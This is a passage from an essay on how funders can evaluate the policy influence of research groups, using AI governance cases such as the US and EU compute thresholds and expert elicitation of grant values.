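| Citations | 400 | 1 |
| Citations per $1 million | 100 | 1 |
| Good done | 20 points | 30 points |
| Good done per $1 million | 5 points | 30 points |

Most of the 400 documents would have made the same argument with another chart. The data improved a decision in ten of them, by 2 points each, for a total of 20. The copied text is worth 100 points, but there was a 70% chance that the agency would have written something equivalent anyway, so the memo is credited with 30 points. The policy group did six times as much good per dollar as the data provider, even though the data provider received 100 times as many citations per dollar.

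The policy group's lead depends on that 70%. If the agency had been 98% likely to write the same text anyway, the memo would be worth only 2 points and the data provider would lead instead. The citation counts would be the same in both cases, so a funder could not use them to decide which group to support.

### When a count becomes a target

Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is the observation that a measure stops being reliable once people are rewarded for raising it. Without such a reward, a policy group collects citations as a by-product of useful work, but if its next grant depends on them, it will look for easier ways to get them. A useful new memo might take three months and get one citation, while splitting an old report into five short briefs might take a week and get four. Even if nobody cheats, groups that keep writing memos will lose money to groups that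 write briefs, and confidential advice and unfashionable topics will suffer most.

Szomszor and Adie describe how the growing use of citation measures in universities distorted researchers' behaviour and prompted calls for reform such as the San Francisco Declaration on Research Assessment and the Leiden Manifesto. Measuring policy citations could have the same effect. In a press release, Overton (2025) promoted an "Impact Reporting Guide" to help universities under funding pressure measure and publicise their influence on policy.

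### The case for using counts as a screen

Citation counts do seem to contain some information about policy influence. Szomszor and Adie found that Overton's data agreed with what British researchers had told their funders about their influence on policy. Policy citations also correlated with reviewers' scores for the impact of research, but only in some disciplines, and Adie works for Overton. Citation counts are also harder to cherry-pick than success stories, because an organisation has less control over who cites it than over which stories it tells.

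Newson and colleagues suggest using automated searches to find cases worth investigating. A funder could start from a list such as FRI's list of citations, or from an Overton search limited to government documents, then pick 20 citations at random and read the relevant passages. If three of them showed that someone had used the research to reach a decision, the best estimate for a group with 400 citations would be about 60 such uses. Because the sample is small, the true number could be from about 13 to 150, but that range is still more informative than the citation count. A funder who wanted a stricter test could count only cases in which someone gave something up to act on the research.

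The funder should also ask each group for examples of influence that left no citation, since a sample of citing documents can't reveal them. It should not reject a group for a low citation count alone. Overton itself says that fewer than 6% of academic papers are cited in policy, and that being uncited implies nothing about quality. The funder should ask about a low count if a group has spent ten years publishing reports for governments and claims wide influence. But it should expect a low count from a two-year-old group that mostly advises officials in private, even if the advice is excellent.

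## How can an evaluator trace a policy change back to research?

To find out whether research changed a decision, an evaluator has to reconstruct how officials made that decision. The claim that the research had influence must be specific enough to test. "The ministry took this clause from the group's memo" could turn out to be false, while "the group shaped the debate" is too vague for any evidence to disprove.

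### Process tracing

Process tracing tests explanations for a single event by looking for the evidence that should exist if each were true. It grew out of the study of historical events, where there is no control group. The evaluator writes down the steps by which the research supposedly influenced the decision, lists rival explanations, and works out what documents or testimony to expect under each.

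Befani and Mayne (2014), in *Process Tracing and Contribution Analysis*, use the invented example of a programme that trains teachers to support girls' education. Girls' test scores rise, perhaps because of the training, or perhaps because a local garment factory that employed many girls closed, giving them more time to study. If the factory is still open, the evaluator can rule out the second explanation. This is a *hoop test*, which an explanation must pass to remain plausible, although passing it proves little. A *smoking-gun test* looks for evidence that would be very unlikely unless the explanation were true. Finding that evidence strongly supports the explanation, but not finding it weakens the explanation only slightly, because many true explanations leave no such evidence.

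Bayes' theorem shows how much each piece of evidence (E) should change the evaluator's confidence in a claim:

odds after = odds before × P(E if the claim is true) ÷ P(E if the claim is false)

Suppose an evaluator starts out 30% confident that a clause came from a group's memo. With invented probabilities, three pieces of evidence would have these effects, each taken separately:

| Evidence | Chance of finding it if the claim is true | Chance if the claim is false | Confidence if found | Confidence if not found |
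|---|---|---|---|---|
| The group sent the memo before officials wrote the clause (hoop) | 99% | 60% | 41% | 1% |
| The clause repeats an unusual mistake from the memo (smoking gun) | 30% | 1% | 93% | 23% |
| A friendly official sent a thank-you letter | 80% | 70% | 33% | 22% |

The letter makes little difference because a friendly official would probably have written it anyway. Befani and Mayne give the same reason why praise from people with a stake in a project is weak evidence. Ten such letters are not much better than one if they all come from the same circle of allies. Evaluators should also write down their tests and probabilities before collecting evidence, and test the group's own account as strictly as rival explanations. Otherwise they may look for smoking guns that support the group and never run the hoop tests that could rule out its claim.

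Process tracing cannot estimate the net effect of a programme, as IIED's *Process tracing with Bayesian updating* acknowledges. IIED, a research institute, has used the method to assess the influence of its own work in Uganda. If an evaluator is 93% confident that officials used the memo, but there was an 80% chance that they would have found a similar clause elsewhere, the memo raised the chance of getting the clause by only about 19 percentage points (0.93 × 0.2). The evaluator also needs evidence for the 80%, such as other groups' drafts that were already in circulation.

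### Contribution analysis and outcome harvesting

Contribution analysis, which the evaluator John Mayne developed, starts from a group's theory of change. The evaluator:

1. defines the question and how much confidence the answer needs
2. sets out the theory, its assumptions and other possible influences
3. gathers the existing evidence
4. writes a first account of the group's contribution and looks for its weakest links
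5. collects new evidence about those links
6. revises the account.

The evaluator can conclude that the group contributed if the theory was plausible, the group did what it planned, the expected steps followed, and other influences either made no significant difference or are included in the explanation. The method doesn't specify how strong the evidence must be, so Befani and Mayne suggest using process tracing for the last two conditions.

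The main advantage of this approach is that the evaluator spends time on the weakest part of the account of how research led to the policy change. For IAPS's paper on chip location, that part is the claim that congressional staff used the paper, so an evaluator should spend most of the budget interviewing them.

In outcome harvesting, the evaluator identifies changes in what people or institutions do, then works backwards to find out whether the group contributed. *Outcome Harvesting* (Wilson-Grau and Britt, 2012) sets out the approach, which suits groups that abandon their original plan when a political opening appears. In CIVICUS's *6 Steps to create your OUTCOME HARVESTING* (2019), the evaluator first designs the harvest, drafts descriptions of outcomes from documents and talks to informants. Someone who knows about the outcome but is independent of the group then confirms it, a step called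 *substantiation*. Finally, the evaluator analyses the results and helps people use them.

Substantiation is the step most worth paying for. The *Outcome Harvesting Substantiation Decisionmaking Tool 2025* (2025) allows groups to skip it for routine monitoring but recommends it when they want to use the results for fundraising. It also says that a sufficiently independent person should lead the process. Even a substantiated harvest will contain mostly successes if the group's own staff supply the outcomes. A funder should also ask for failures and harmful results, and choose at random which outcomes to check.

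### Interviews that conceal their purpose

Officials who know which group an evaluator is asking about may exaggerate its influence out of politeness. The bellwether method, named after people whose views indicate where policy is heading, avoids a similar problem by not telling interviewees in advance which issue is being studied. Harvard Family Research Project's *Evaluating an Issue's Position on the Policy Agenda* describes its use in a campaign for universal preschool in California. Legislators, journalists, business leaders and others knew only that the interview would cover education policy for children. The interviewer first asked for the top three issues on the state's whole policy agenda, and only later mentioned preschool. Innovation Network's *Unique Methods in Advocacy Evaluation* says that at least some interviewees should have no connection with the issue.

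An evaluator comparing think tanks can interview officials without revealing which organisation is being assessed. The interviewer might ask an official which analyses affected a rule, then where a particular clause came from, and only then show a list of reports, which could include one that does not exist. If 30% of officials say they used the organisation's report and 12% say they used the imaginary one, the evaluator should not accept the 30% as accurate. Interviews can also miss real influence, because officials may have forgotten where an idea came from or heard it from a colleague who didn't name the source.

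### How compute thresholds entered US and EU rules

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train an AI model. In October 2023, President Biden's executive order on AI required developers to report on models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. In December, EU negotiators agreed that the AI Act would presume a general-purpose model to pose "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Because these rules contain numbers, they should be easier to trace back to research than most.

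Among research papers, *Frontier AI Regulation* has the best claim to influence. Markus Anderljung of GovAI published it in July 2023 with 23 co-authors from think tanks, universities and AI companies. It suggested training compute as a simple way to decide which models a law should cover, and gave 10²⁶ operations as an example. The executive order used the same figure three months later.

There are at least three other explanations. AI companies had already proposed the idea. In May 2023 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told a Senate hearing that a compute threshold would be the easiest way to decide which models needed a licence. The White House also had its own experts. Ben Buchanan, its adviser on AI, had written about compute as a driver of AI progress while at CSET in 2020. It had private advisers too. Politico reported in December 2023 that RAND, a large think tank, had played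 a key part in drafting the order and advanced its reporting requirements, citing a researcher who knew about the drafting and a recording of an internal RAND meeting.

Officials could also have arrived at 10²⁶ independently. Epoch estimates that training GPT-4, then the leading model, took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations. The next power of ten was an obvious choice for anyone who wanted to cover future models but not existing ones.

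*Frontier AI Regulation* passes the hoop tests, since it came out before the order and some of its authors were well placed to reach officials. The other explanations also pass. The order cites no source for its threshold, so its text contains no smoking gun. The matching number is only modest evidence. If the drafters had a 90% chance of choosing 10²⁶ when relying on the paper and a 45% chance otherwise, the match would double the odds that they relied on it, raising an initial confidence of 20% to 33%. RAND's role does not rule out the paper's influence, because RAND's staff could have read it.

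If the drafters did rely on the paper, there was perhaps a 40% chance that they would otherwise have chosen a different number, and a 15% chance that they would not have used a compute threshold at all. The paper's expected contribution is then about 13 percentage points to the choice of number and 5 to the use of a threshold. These inputs are guesses, and someone else could reasonably double or halve them. But the public evidence does not support giving one paper most of the credit, and GovAI would have to share even this smaller amount with its co-authors' employers.

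The evidence that the paper influenced the EU threshold is weaker. The European Parliament's position of June 2023 imposed duties on foundation models, which are large models that can be adapted to many tasks, but it set no compute threshold. In September The Future Society, a think tank active in Brussels, proposed stricter duties for more capable general-purpose models. Spain, then chairing the talks between member states, proposed a tiered approach in October, and the American order followed at the end of that month. Any of these could have influenced the final text. The European Commission later explained that the 10²⁵ threshold covered GPT-4 and probably Google's Gemini, which suggests that negotiators chose the number for the models it would cover rather than copying it from a paper or the American order.

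A funder can be more confident that the field as a whole influenced a policy than that any one group did. Open Philanthropy had funded GovAI, CSET, Epoch and RAND, and in April 2023 Luke Muehlhauser, who worked there, publicly suggested tracking advanced chips and licensing frontier models. Because Open Philanthropy funded several of the routes by which research may have reached policymakers, its grants together probably made some difference, whichever route mattered most. It could use Shapley values to divide the credit among the groups, but it would still need to know what each had added.

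President Trump revoked the American order in January 2025, less than 15 months after Biden signed it and before the Commerce Department had finalised a permanent reporting rule. The EU threshold became law in 2024, its duties began to apply in August 2025, and the Act let the Commission enforce them from August 2026. California adopted the 10²⁶ threshold in SB 53, a frontier AI law signed in September 2025. An evaluator who assumed in late 2023 that the American threshold would be a lasting federal rule would have greatly overestimated its direct effect, while one who assumed in early 2025 that it would have no further influence would have missed its later adoption in California.

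### What grantees report about themselves

The AI Act also shows the limits of asking grantees what they achieved. The European AI & Society Fund's *Impact report* (2023) summarises what 16 grantees told the fund in April 2023. It credits their close collaboration with "tangible victories" in the European Parliament, which adopted civil society positions on biometric identification, emotion recognition and predictive policing. It also says the funding significantly increased every grantee's capacity.

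The claim about biometric identification has some outside support. Brando Benifei, one of the two members of the European Parliament who led its work on the Act, publicly acknowledged that two of the grantees' campaigns had helped to bring facial recognition into the negotiations. This is better evidence than a grantee's own word because Benifei took part in the negotiations. But politicians also often thank their allies, and helping to raise a subject is a smaller achievement than changing the law.

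The victories were also provisional, because Parliament still had to negotiate with member states. The final Act lets police use live facial recognition in public places for some purposes, including searches for missing people and for suspects in serious crimes. Its ban on emotion recognition covers only workplaces and schools, with exceptions for medical and safety uses. The grantees may still have done a lot of good, since the Act might have been weaker without them, but a funder can't work out how much from a summary of the grantees' own reports.

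The report is still useful as a list of claims to check. A funder could pick three and ask officials from the Commission and from governments that opposed the bans what had influenced their positions. It could also compare when the drafts of the law changed with when the grantees made their submissions.

### The REF, the largest trial of written case studies

Britain has tested narrative evidence on a far larger scale. Its Research Excellence Framework (REF) grades university research and helps to allocate about £2 billion a year. Since 2014, universities have had to submit case studies on how their research affected the world outside academia, and panels of academics and research users score them. The case studies counted for 20% of the assessment in 2014 and 25% in 2021, when, by Technopolis's count, panels reviewed 6,781 of them.

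The 2021 Research Excellence Framework (REF) cost £471 million, up from £246 million in 2014 (Times Higher Education, *Cost of REF doubled to £471 million for 2021 exercise*, 2023). Universities spent £141 million of this on preparing their impact statements, or about £21,000 per case study (Times Higher Education, *Universities spent average £3 million each on 2021 REF*). The total cost was 3–4% of the funding that depended on the exercise, compared with an estimated 12% for competitive project grants. About a fifth of universities called the REF good value for money, another fifth called it low value, and the rest called it moderate.

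Reviews differ on its reliability. RAND's European branch evaluated the 2014 process and concluded that it had worked. In *REF 2014 Shows That Research Impact Can Be Assessed* (2015), RAND reports that a large majority of panellists thought they could judge impact fairly, reliably and robustly. Panellists found it harder to assess effects on policy and cases in which research had stopped something from happening. AI governance groups often aim for both kinds of impact. RAND also recommended giving panellists access to the supporting evidence and asked how future exercises could avoid false claims.

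In *REF impact*, Watermeyer (2018) reports interviews with assessors from the social sciences, arts and humanities. Nearly all admitted that they had either avoided the supporting evidence or looked at it only superficially. One said, "So really we ignored it", and explained that panels had instructions to check it only if there was a problem. Others worried that good writing had swayed them, or that they could not tell whether a testimonial came from a friend of the researcher.

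Both accounts could be accurate, because panellists can discuss a case, agree on a score and feel confident in it without checking whether the story is true. A better test of reliability would have two panels score the same cases separately, while investigators checked the facts in a random sample. Universities also choose which cases to submit, and some worried that hard-to-document effects would be left out.

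The next REF, in 2029, will keep the 25% weighting and much the same template, according to interim guidance summarised by Ulster University. A philanthropic funder could improve on the REF at little cost by reading fewer case studies and checking each one properly. At the REF's average, preparing three case studies from each of ten groups would cost about £620,000, which would be too much for a donor giving away £2 million.

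### How to check influence that must stay private

Some groups cannot publish their best evidence. Officials may have asked for advice in confidence, and publicity may harm work still under way. Defenders of forecasting say this is why groups such as FRI have little public evidence of impact.

*Advocacy Impact Evaluation* (Patton, 2008) describes an evaluation of a nine-month campaign to influence a US Supreme Court decision, to which several foundations had committed more than $2 million. The evaluators read hundreds of documents, interviewed 45 people, including the lawyers who had argued each side of the case, and tried to rule out other explanations. They concluded that the campaign had "contributed significantly" to the decision. But they could not interview the justices, so they had no direct evidence about the last and most important step.

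Nobody outside a small group could check that conclusion, because the campaigners feared that publishing the report would alert their opponents. The evaluators circulated it only on paper and agreed to reconsider its release every year. In nearly 40 years of evaluation, Patton had never had this problem with a successful, well-documented project. The foundations could read the full report and use it to decide whether to fund similar work, but other donors had to rely on Patton's account.

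A funder without the money for 45 interviews can start with confidential references. Any established group can find three officials who admire it, so the funder should ask for a list of everyone the group has briefed on an issue and choose whom to call. The most useful questions are what the official did differently after the briefing and what they would have done without it. Some officials won't be allowed to answer, and the funder should not count their silence against the group.

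A trusted third party, such as a former official with no ties to the research group, could sign a confidentiality agreement, read the group's emails and memos, speak to the recipients, and tell the funder only how well each claim of influence held up. The funder should pay the reviewer, and the reviewer should choose which claims to check, because a reviewer who depends on the group for either will tend to see its best cases. Independent reviewers may be hard to find in a field where so many people know each other, so a retired official from another area of policy may be a better choice than a well-informed friend of the group.

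Groups can also record predictions of their influence before a decision. In January, for example, a group might write that an agency's draft rule, due in June, has a 50% chance of including a certain test if the group advises the agency and a 20% chance if it does not. The group could then leave the dated statement with a lawyer or publish a cryptographic hash of it, a short code that does not reveal the text but would no longer match it if anyone changed a word. When the rule comes out, the funder can read the statement and know that the group did not invent the claim afterwards.

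A group could still seal 20 statements and reveal only the three that came true, so a third party should hold a complete list. A correct prediction also does not prove influence, because a well-connected group may already know what the agency plans to do. In this example, the inclusion of the test would support the 50% forecast, but nobody would see what the agency would have done without the advice, so the funder would still need to ask the agency's staff about the 20%.

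### Whether to judge the campaign or the organisation

Steven Teles and Mark Schmitt doubt that funders can learn much about individual projects by tracing policy changes in this way. In *The Elusive Craft of Evaluating Advocacy* (2011), they compare the American campaigns for health care reform and for a limit on carbon emissions. Both campaigns spent years building coalitions, winning over businesses and preparing legislation. In 2010 Congress passed the health care law, but the climate bill never reached the Senate floor. Teles and Schmitt think the difference may have been mostly luck. If so, an evaluator who studied the two results would learn the wrong lessons about strategy.

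Teles and Schmitt also argue that politics keeps changing. For example, flooding Congress with phone calls worked until everyone did it. A cause can make no visible progress for decades and then succeed suddenly, while an early win can mobilise opponents or persuade politicians that they have already dealt with the problem. They therefore advise funders to make many different bets, judge the whole portfolio over a long period, and assess organisations instead of projects. Funders should look for *strategic capacity*, the ability to notice political changes and adapt to them. Assessing it requires grant officers who know the field well, read the organisation's work and hear what others in the network think of the organisation. Teles and Schmitt warn that these opinions may be too harsh when they come from rivals and too generous when they come from friends.

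Holley, Carr and King, three staff members of the Walton Family Foundation, disagreed. They think a funder can agree with each group in advance on who will achieve what, by when and how anyone will know, and still let the group change the plan later. They describe *The Widget Effect*, a report on teacher evaluation that the foundation helped to fund and that the US education secretary later cited in a speech. For the next report by the group that wrote it, they chose to measure media coverage and downloads, which mostly reflect attention. The secretary's speech was better evidence of influence, but it didn't show that any rule had changed.

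Redstone Strategy Group, a consultancy, made a stronger objection in *Assessing Advocacy*. It cited the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's finding that experts develop reliable intuition only in fairly regular environments where they can practise for a long time. If politics is as irregular as Teles and Schmitt believe, a grant officer's feel for it may be unreliable. Redstone proposes scoring nine conditions for a campaign's success, such as an open political window and powerful supporters in government, with and without the proposed grant. In one state, it put the chance of a stronger renewable energy requirement at about 90% with the funder's grants, and the contribution of the broad coalition those grants would support at 50%. Redstone concedes that such estimates generally have large margins of error, but making them requires a grant officer to state what difference the money will make.

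Julia Coffman, who specialises in evaluating advocacy, agreed that this was hard but replied that evaluators had more tools than randomised trials. Evaluators can help a group state its assumptions early and then find out which were wrong. In Firetail's *A shield not a sword*, a later interview with both authors, Teles similarly accepts measurement that helps an organisation improve, but worries that it will become an audit once donors start looking at it.

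Teles and Schmitt are right that one success is weak evidence of skill. In the compute-threshold case, even a full record of who influenced whom would not show whether GovAI would succeed next time. But a funder who stops studying individual cases has to judge skill by reputation, and in AI governance most of the people who could vouch for a group compete with it, work with it or depend on the same donor.

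Tracing a few randomly chosen claims can at least show whether a group describes its own influence accurately. If outside evidence supports eight out of ten, the funder has some reason to trust the claims nobody has checked, but if it supports only two, the funder should discount them, however impressive the group's best success was. The funder can also ask what the group did when a campaign was failing, and read its memos from the time to see whether it noticed the problem and changed course. Doing so is evidence of strategic capacity even if the campaign lost.

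## Can expert judgement produce comparable numbers?

Case studies might show that an agency copied a group's memo into a rule, and that a fellowship helped ten people into government jobs they would not otherwise have taken. A funder would still have to decide which was worth more. It can ask well-informed people for a *relative estimate*, a judgement of the form "grant A was worth x to y times as much as grant B". Or it can estimate each step in both theories of change and multiply the estimates together. Researchers have tried both approaches on AI governance groups, and the numbers varied too much for anything but rough comparisons.

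### Six researchers value nine grants

In *An experiment eliciting relative estimates for Open Philanthropy's 2018 AI safety grants*, Sempere asked six researchers to value all nine grants of more than $10,000 that Open Philanthropy made in 2018 to reduce risks from AI. One grant of $429,770 funded research on the global politics of AI by the Oxford University group that is now GovAI. Others went to AI Impacts, which studies how AI might develop ($100,000), to safety research at Berkeley ($1.145 million) and to a seminar series on AI policy at the Wilson Center, a Washington think tank ($400,000).

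Sempere picked friends and colleagues who already knew something about Open Philanthropy's grants. He asked them to estimate, with hindsight, the counterfactual value of each grant rather than of the project it paid for.

The participants first used an app that showed them two grants at a time and asked how many times as valuable one was as the other. They could answer with a range such as "1 to 10", which the app treated as having a 90% chance of containing the true ratio. One participant gave that range for the Wilson Center's seminars compared with a Stanford project on machine-learning security, noting that neither seemed to have led to much. The app then combined all of a person's answers into a value for each grant.

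Participants also filled in a hierarchical tree. Sempere had sorted the nine grants into five clusters, one of which was AI governance. Participants compared each grant with a reference grant in its cluster, and each cluster with one year of work by Paul Christiano, a leading AI safety researcher. The software could then compare any two grants by multiplying and dividing along the branches. To use invented numbers, if the Wilson Center's seminars were worth 0.2 times the Berkeley grant, the Berkeley grant was worth 0.5 Christiano years, and the Oxford grant was worth 2 Christiano years, then the seminars would be worth 0.05 times the Oxford grant (0.2 × 0.5 ÷ 2). A mistake about the Berkeley grant would also distort the result for the seminars, because they were in the same cluster.

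After seeing both sets of results side by side, each participant gave a best guess. About a month later, the group spent an hour going through the grants and discussing their disagreements. They then divided roughly 100 units of value among the nine grants, a method some found easier than comparing pairs.

The app and the tree often produced incompatible results for the same person. Five people used both methods on nine grants, giving 45 pairs of ranges. In 19 pairs, the two ranges did not overlap. If each range had a 90% chance of containing the true value, both ranges in a pair would contain it at least 80% of the time, so no more than about nine pairs should have failed to overlap. So the participants were much less certain of their own views than their ranges implied.

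Many participants attributed most of the value to a single grant. One gave the Oxford grant 71 of the 100 units, 3.3 times as much as the runner-up, a scholarship for two researchers. Participants generally considered several other grants close to worthless, and disagreed about how much harm some might have done. If value is this concentrated, a funder mainly needs the panel to identify the best grant, and the exact order of the rest matters little. But a panel that misjudges the best grant will get most of the total wrong.

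The app also handled harmful grants badly. A ratio of −5 could mean that two grants are worth 10 and −2 points, or −10 and 2, so it doesn't show which grant is harmful. Sempere had also planned to combine answers with a geometric mean, which doesn't work when some of the numbers are negative.

The exercise took 20 to 40 hours, or about 2.6 to 4.9 hours per grant. At $100 an hour, that is less than $500 per grant, a small fraction of the £21,000 that British universities spent on each REF case study. Sempere thought practice might reduce the time to an hour per grant.

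### Does agreement after a discussion mean accuracy?

After the discussion, one participant's range for the Oxford grant was 0.1 to 1,000, another's was 48 to 90 and a third's was −16 to 54. The other three ranges all lay between 20 and 233. Sempere describes the final estimates as mostly in agreement because these ranges all overlap. But a range of 0.1 to 1,000 overlaps with almost any other, and 48 to 90 overlaps with −16 to 54 only between 48 and 54. The participant who answered −16 to 54 thought the grant may have done harm, which is a serious disagreement with the one who answered 48 to 90.

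It is also hard to tell how much the discussion changed the estimates, because participants accidentally gave means before it and medians after it, and one participant only read the notes. The published results contain at least one impossible entry, a range of 250 to 320 from a researcher whose median for the same grant was 35.

Sempere considers convergence a weak but positive sign of accuracy. People who share what they know should tend to agree, and a group may do better if it defers to the member who knows most about each grant. But people may also converge because of groupthink. A few months earlier, Sempere had run a similar exercise without a discussion, described in *Valuing research works by eliciting comparisons from EA researchers* (Sempere, 2022). Gavin Leech, who took part in both, proposed adding a discussion but warned that it would be less useful if some participants were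 more persuasive or had higher status than others.

Discussion also can't correct an error that everyone shares. All the participants received the same briefing from Sempere, which contained some opinions as well as facts. Suppose each person's estimate is typically off by a factor of four for individual reasons, and the briefing shifts everyone's estimate by a further factor of three in the same wrong direction. Averaging six people's estimates reduces the individual error to a factor of about 1.8 but leaves the shared error unchanged. If the participants then talk until they agree, their agreement will make the estimates look more accurate than they are.

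Sempere suggests a better test, in which a separate group values the same grants independently. Groupthink within either group could not explain agreement between the two, although both might still share the assumptions of their field. A funder can also learn more from a single panel by keeping the private estimates its members made before the discussion. Leech suggests allocating some of the money according to those earlier rankings. If the estimated value of a grant rises tenfold after an hour's discussion, the funder should ask which fact changed the panel members' minds, and check it.

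### Would more comparisons or more people help?

In the earlier exercise, six researchers each spent one to two hours comparing 15 pieces of research. These ranged from a comment on an internet forum to *The Mathematical Theory of Communication*, Claude Shannon's founding work on information theory, and included Sempere's own 2021 reviews of organisations. The app chose which pairs to compare so that nobody could rank A above B, B above C and C above A. Four of the researchers later valued the 2018 grants as well.

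The researchers mostly agreed on the order of the items but not on the size of the differences. One researcher judged the most valuable item to be worth about 100,000 times as much as the least valuable, while another put the ratio at about 4 trillion. Individuals also contradicted themselves. Misha Yagudin's comparisons through two intermediate items implied that one piece of research was worth 400 times as much as another (2 × 100 × 2), but when comparing the two directly, Yagudin answered 33.

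Moss (2022), in *Estimating value from pairwise comparisons*, reanalysed the answers. Moss assumed that each answer was the true ratio multiplied by a random error, so that

log(answer for A compared with B) = log(value of A) − log(value of B) + error

which a standard regression can estimate. For five of the six researchers, a typical answer was off by a factor of about 2.4 to 2.8. For Leech the factor was about nine, mainly because of four unusual answers. Moss found an overall agreement of 0.70 between the researchers, where 1 would be perfect. But even after pooling all six, the 95% range for the value of Shannon's work was 44 to 10,740 times that of the reference paper.

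The 0.70 makes the method look better than it is, because the list was so varied that almost anyone would put Shannon's work above a forum comment. Funders usually have to choose between groups that are closer in value. If one group is worth twice as much as another, and answers are typically off by a factor of 2.4, a single comparison will get the order wrong about one time in five, even before allowing for disagreement between people.

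Moss advises participants not to try to be consistent. Someone who works out each answer from earlier ones will repeat any mistakes in them, whereas judging each question afresh allows the errors to average out.

A larger panel reduces random error but can't fix a vague question. *Results of an informal survey on AI grantmaking* reports 50 usable responses from a blogger's readers with experience in AI safety. Respondents valued policy work, journalism and other goods in a common unit: one extra technical researcher graduating from a programme like MATS. The median respondent thought such a researcher was worth as much as $125,000 given to a good grantmaker. In the survey, improving US AI policy by five percentage points was equivalent to about $8 million, or to 93 typical policy staff.

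One commenter found $8 million implausibly low, given that the US government can make binding rules for all the leading AI companies and has a $6 trillion budget. Another replied that influential think tanks were asking for only $2–5 million, so $8 million might buy such an improvement. Other commenters disagreed about what "five percentage points" meant, and one of them quoted the survey's definition but still found the term poorly defined. This matters to funders because comparing policy groups with training programmes depends on such an exchange rate.

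The Quantified Uncertainty Research Institute (QURI), where Sempere did this work, later wrote relative estimates as short computer programs. Suppose one fellowship trains 40 people and another trains 20 similar people, and a trained person could be worth anywhere from 1 to 1,000 points. Separate estimates of 40 to 40,000 points and 20 to 20,000 points make it unclear which fellowship is better. A program can use the same uncertain value per person for both, which shows that the larger fellowship is worth about twice as much whatever that value is. In 2023 QURI demonstrated the approach on animal charities, as an alternative to Animal Charity Evaluators' scoring rubric (Sempere, *Relative values for animal suffering and ACE Top Charities*).

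QURI's more recent work included using language models to evaluate strategy documents, according to Foresight Institute's *Ozzie Gooen*. But in June 2026 its founder announced in *QURI is moving into maintenance mode* that QURI would stop new research and software development, and left for an AI safety job at Google DeepMind. Funders can still use the existing tools, but QURI has no full-time staff to improve the method.

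### Multiplying through a theory of change

Sempere recommends relative estimates for fairly minor decisions, and multiplying through the steps of a group's theory of change for important ones. Sempere tried this on GovAI in 2022, using quick guesses about one way in which it might reduce existential risk, meaning the risk of human extinction or a comparably permanent disaster:

- a 12% chance that somebody builds artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI as capable as people at most intellectual work, before 2030
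- a 30% chance that this happens in Britain, if it happens by then
- a 90% chance that Google DeepMind is the developer, if it happens in Britain
- an increase from 50% to 55% in the chance that it goes well, thanks to GovAI.

The 12% illustrates the method and is not a current forecast. A funder who now put the probability at 48% would get a result four times as high.

These inputs multiply to 0.12 × 0.30 × 0.90 × 0.05, or about 0.16%. Sempere's post gives 0.081%, exactly half the correct product. The calculation probably also multiplied by the initial 50%, which was unnecessary because 0.05 is already the full increase from 50% to 55%. The extra factor would be right only if GovAI had raised the chance of a good outcome by 5% of its starting value, from 50% to 52.5%.

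Sempere then replaced the single numbers with ranges, such as 1% to 30% for AGI before 2030 and 0.1 to 10 percentage points for GovAI's effect. The post gives the result as 0.52%, but the ranges as written have a mean of about 0.052%, so the published figure seems to be ten times too high. A few lines later, the post uses 0.72%. To convert the result into dollars, Sempere borrowed an estimate that donors should be willing to pay $100 million to $1 billion for each 0.01-percentage-point reduction in existential risk.

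| Version of the calculation | Reduction in risk | Implied value |
|---|---|---|
| Single numbers, multiplied correctly | 0.16% | $1.6–16 billion |
| Single numbers, as published | 0.081% | $0.8–8 billion |
| Ranges, calculated correctly | 0.052% | $0.5–5 billion |
| Ranges, as published | 0.52% | $5–52 billion |
| Figure used in the post's conclusion | 0.72% | $7–72 billion |

The highest figure is almost 14 times the lowest. Sempere's conclusion that GovAI looked like an outstanding opportunity holds in every version, because even $500 million is about 40 times what GovAI spent in 2025. But a funder comparing GovAI with another policy group could easily reverse the ranking by using a different row.

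Most of the uncertainty would remain even if the arithmetic were correct. With Sempere's ranges, the result has about a 90% chance of lying between 0.0006% and 0.2%, and its median is about 0.011%. The mean is five times higher because a few very favourable combinations of inputs pull it up. If a funder calculated the impact of a second group using equally wide and independent ranges, and the best guess for that group was three times GovAI's, the chance that the second group has more impact would be only about 67%. If the best guess was ten times GovAI's, the chance would be 82%.

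The comparison is more reliable if some of the uncertainty is common to both groups. For example, if both groups' impact depends on AGI arriving before 2030, a later date would reduce both values equally. When the groups differ only in how much they improve the outcome, a group with three times the estimated impact has about a 71% chance of being better, and one with ten times has about an 88% chance. A funder should therefore use the same assumptions about AI progress for every group instead of letting each group choose its own.

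GovAI's effect on the outcome is the least certain input and has the least evidence behind it. Sempere based the five points mostly on the appointment of GovAI's founder, Allan Dafoe, as head of long-term strategy and governance at DeepMind. Sempere admitted this was crude, and that a better estimate might be anywhere from less than half a point to more than five. The appointment shows that GovAI had produced someone a leading AI company wanted to hire, but not how much safer DeepMind became.

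The calculation could also be too low, because it covers only one route. It leaves out any influence GovAI has on American companies or on AI built after 2030. One reader of the draft objected that the calculation also omitted what they saw as GovAI's main contribution, attracting and training people for the field, but the same reader thought the result was too optimistic. Adding more routes would make the estimate more complete but require more guesses.

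Still, readers can find the missing factor of two in Sempere's calculation, or replace the 5 points with 1. One participant gave the Oxford grant 71 units but shared few of the reasons, so readers can't check or adjust that number in the same way.

### How Coefficient Giving calculates impact

Coefficient's staff use such calculations regularly, mainly for grants in global health and wellbeing. Hickman (2025), in *Guide to Back-of-the-Envelope Calculations for Global Health and Wellbeing*, published in November, just before Open Philanthropy changed its name, reduces the method to one formula:

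social return on investment = benefits per year × years of benefits × chance of success ÷ cost

The unit of benefit is the value of giving $1 to someone who earns $50,000 a year. An extra dollar matters more to a poorer person, so $1 for someone who earns $500 a year counts as about 100 units. A year of healthy life counts as 100,000 units, roughly the value of doubling someone's income for three years. Grants generally need to return slightly more than 2,000 units per dollar, a level the staff call the bar.

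Hickman also explains how staff estimate the counterfactual. For a policy that a later government might reverse, they estimate how long it will last. For a discovery that somebody else would eventually have made, they estimate how much sooner the grant will make it happen, with five years as the default. If several funders support a project, Coefficient takes credit in proportion to its share of the cost. Staff make a subjective estimate when they don't know what the others spent, which is common in policy campaigns.

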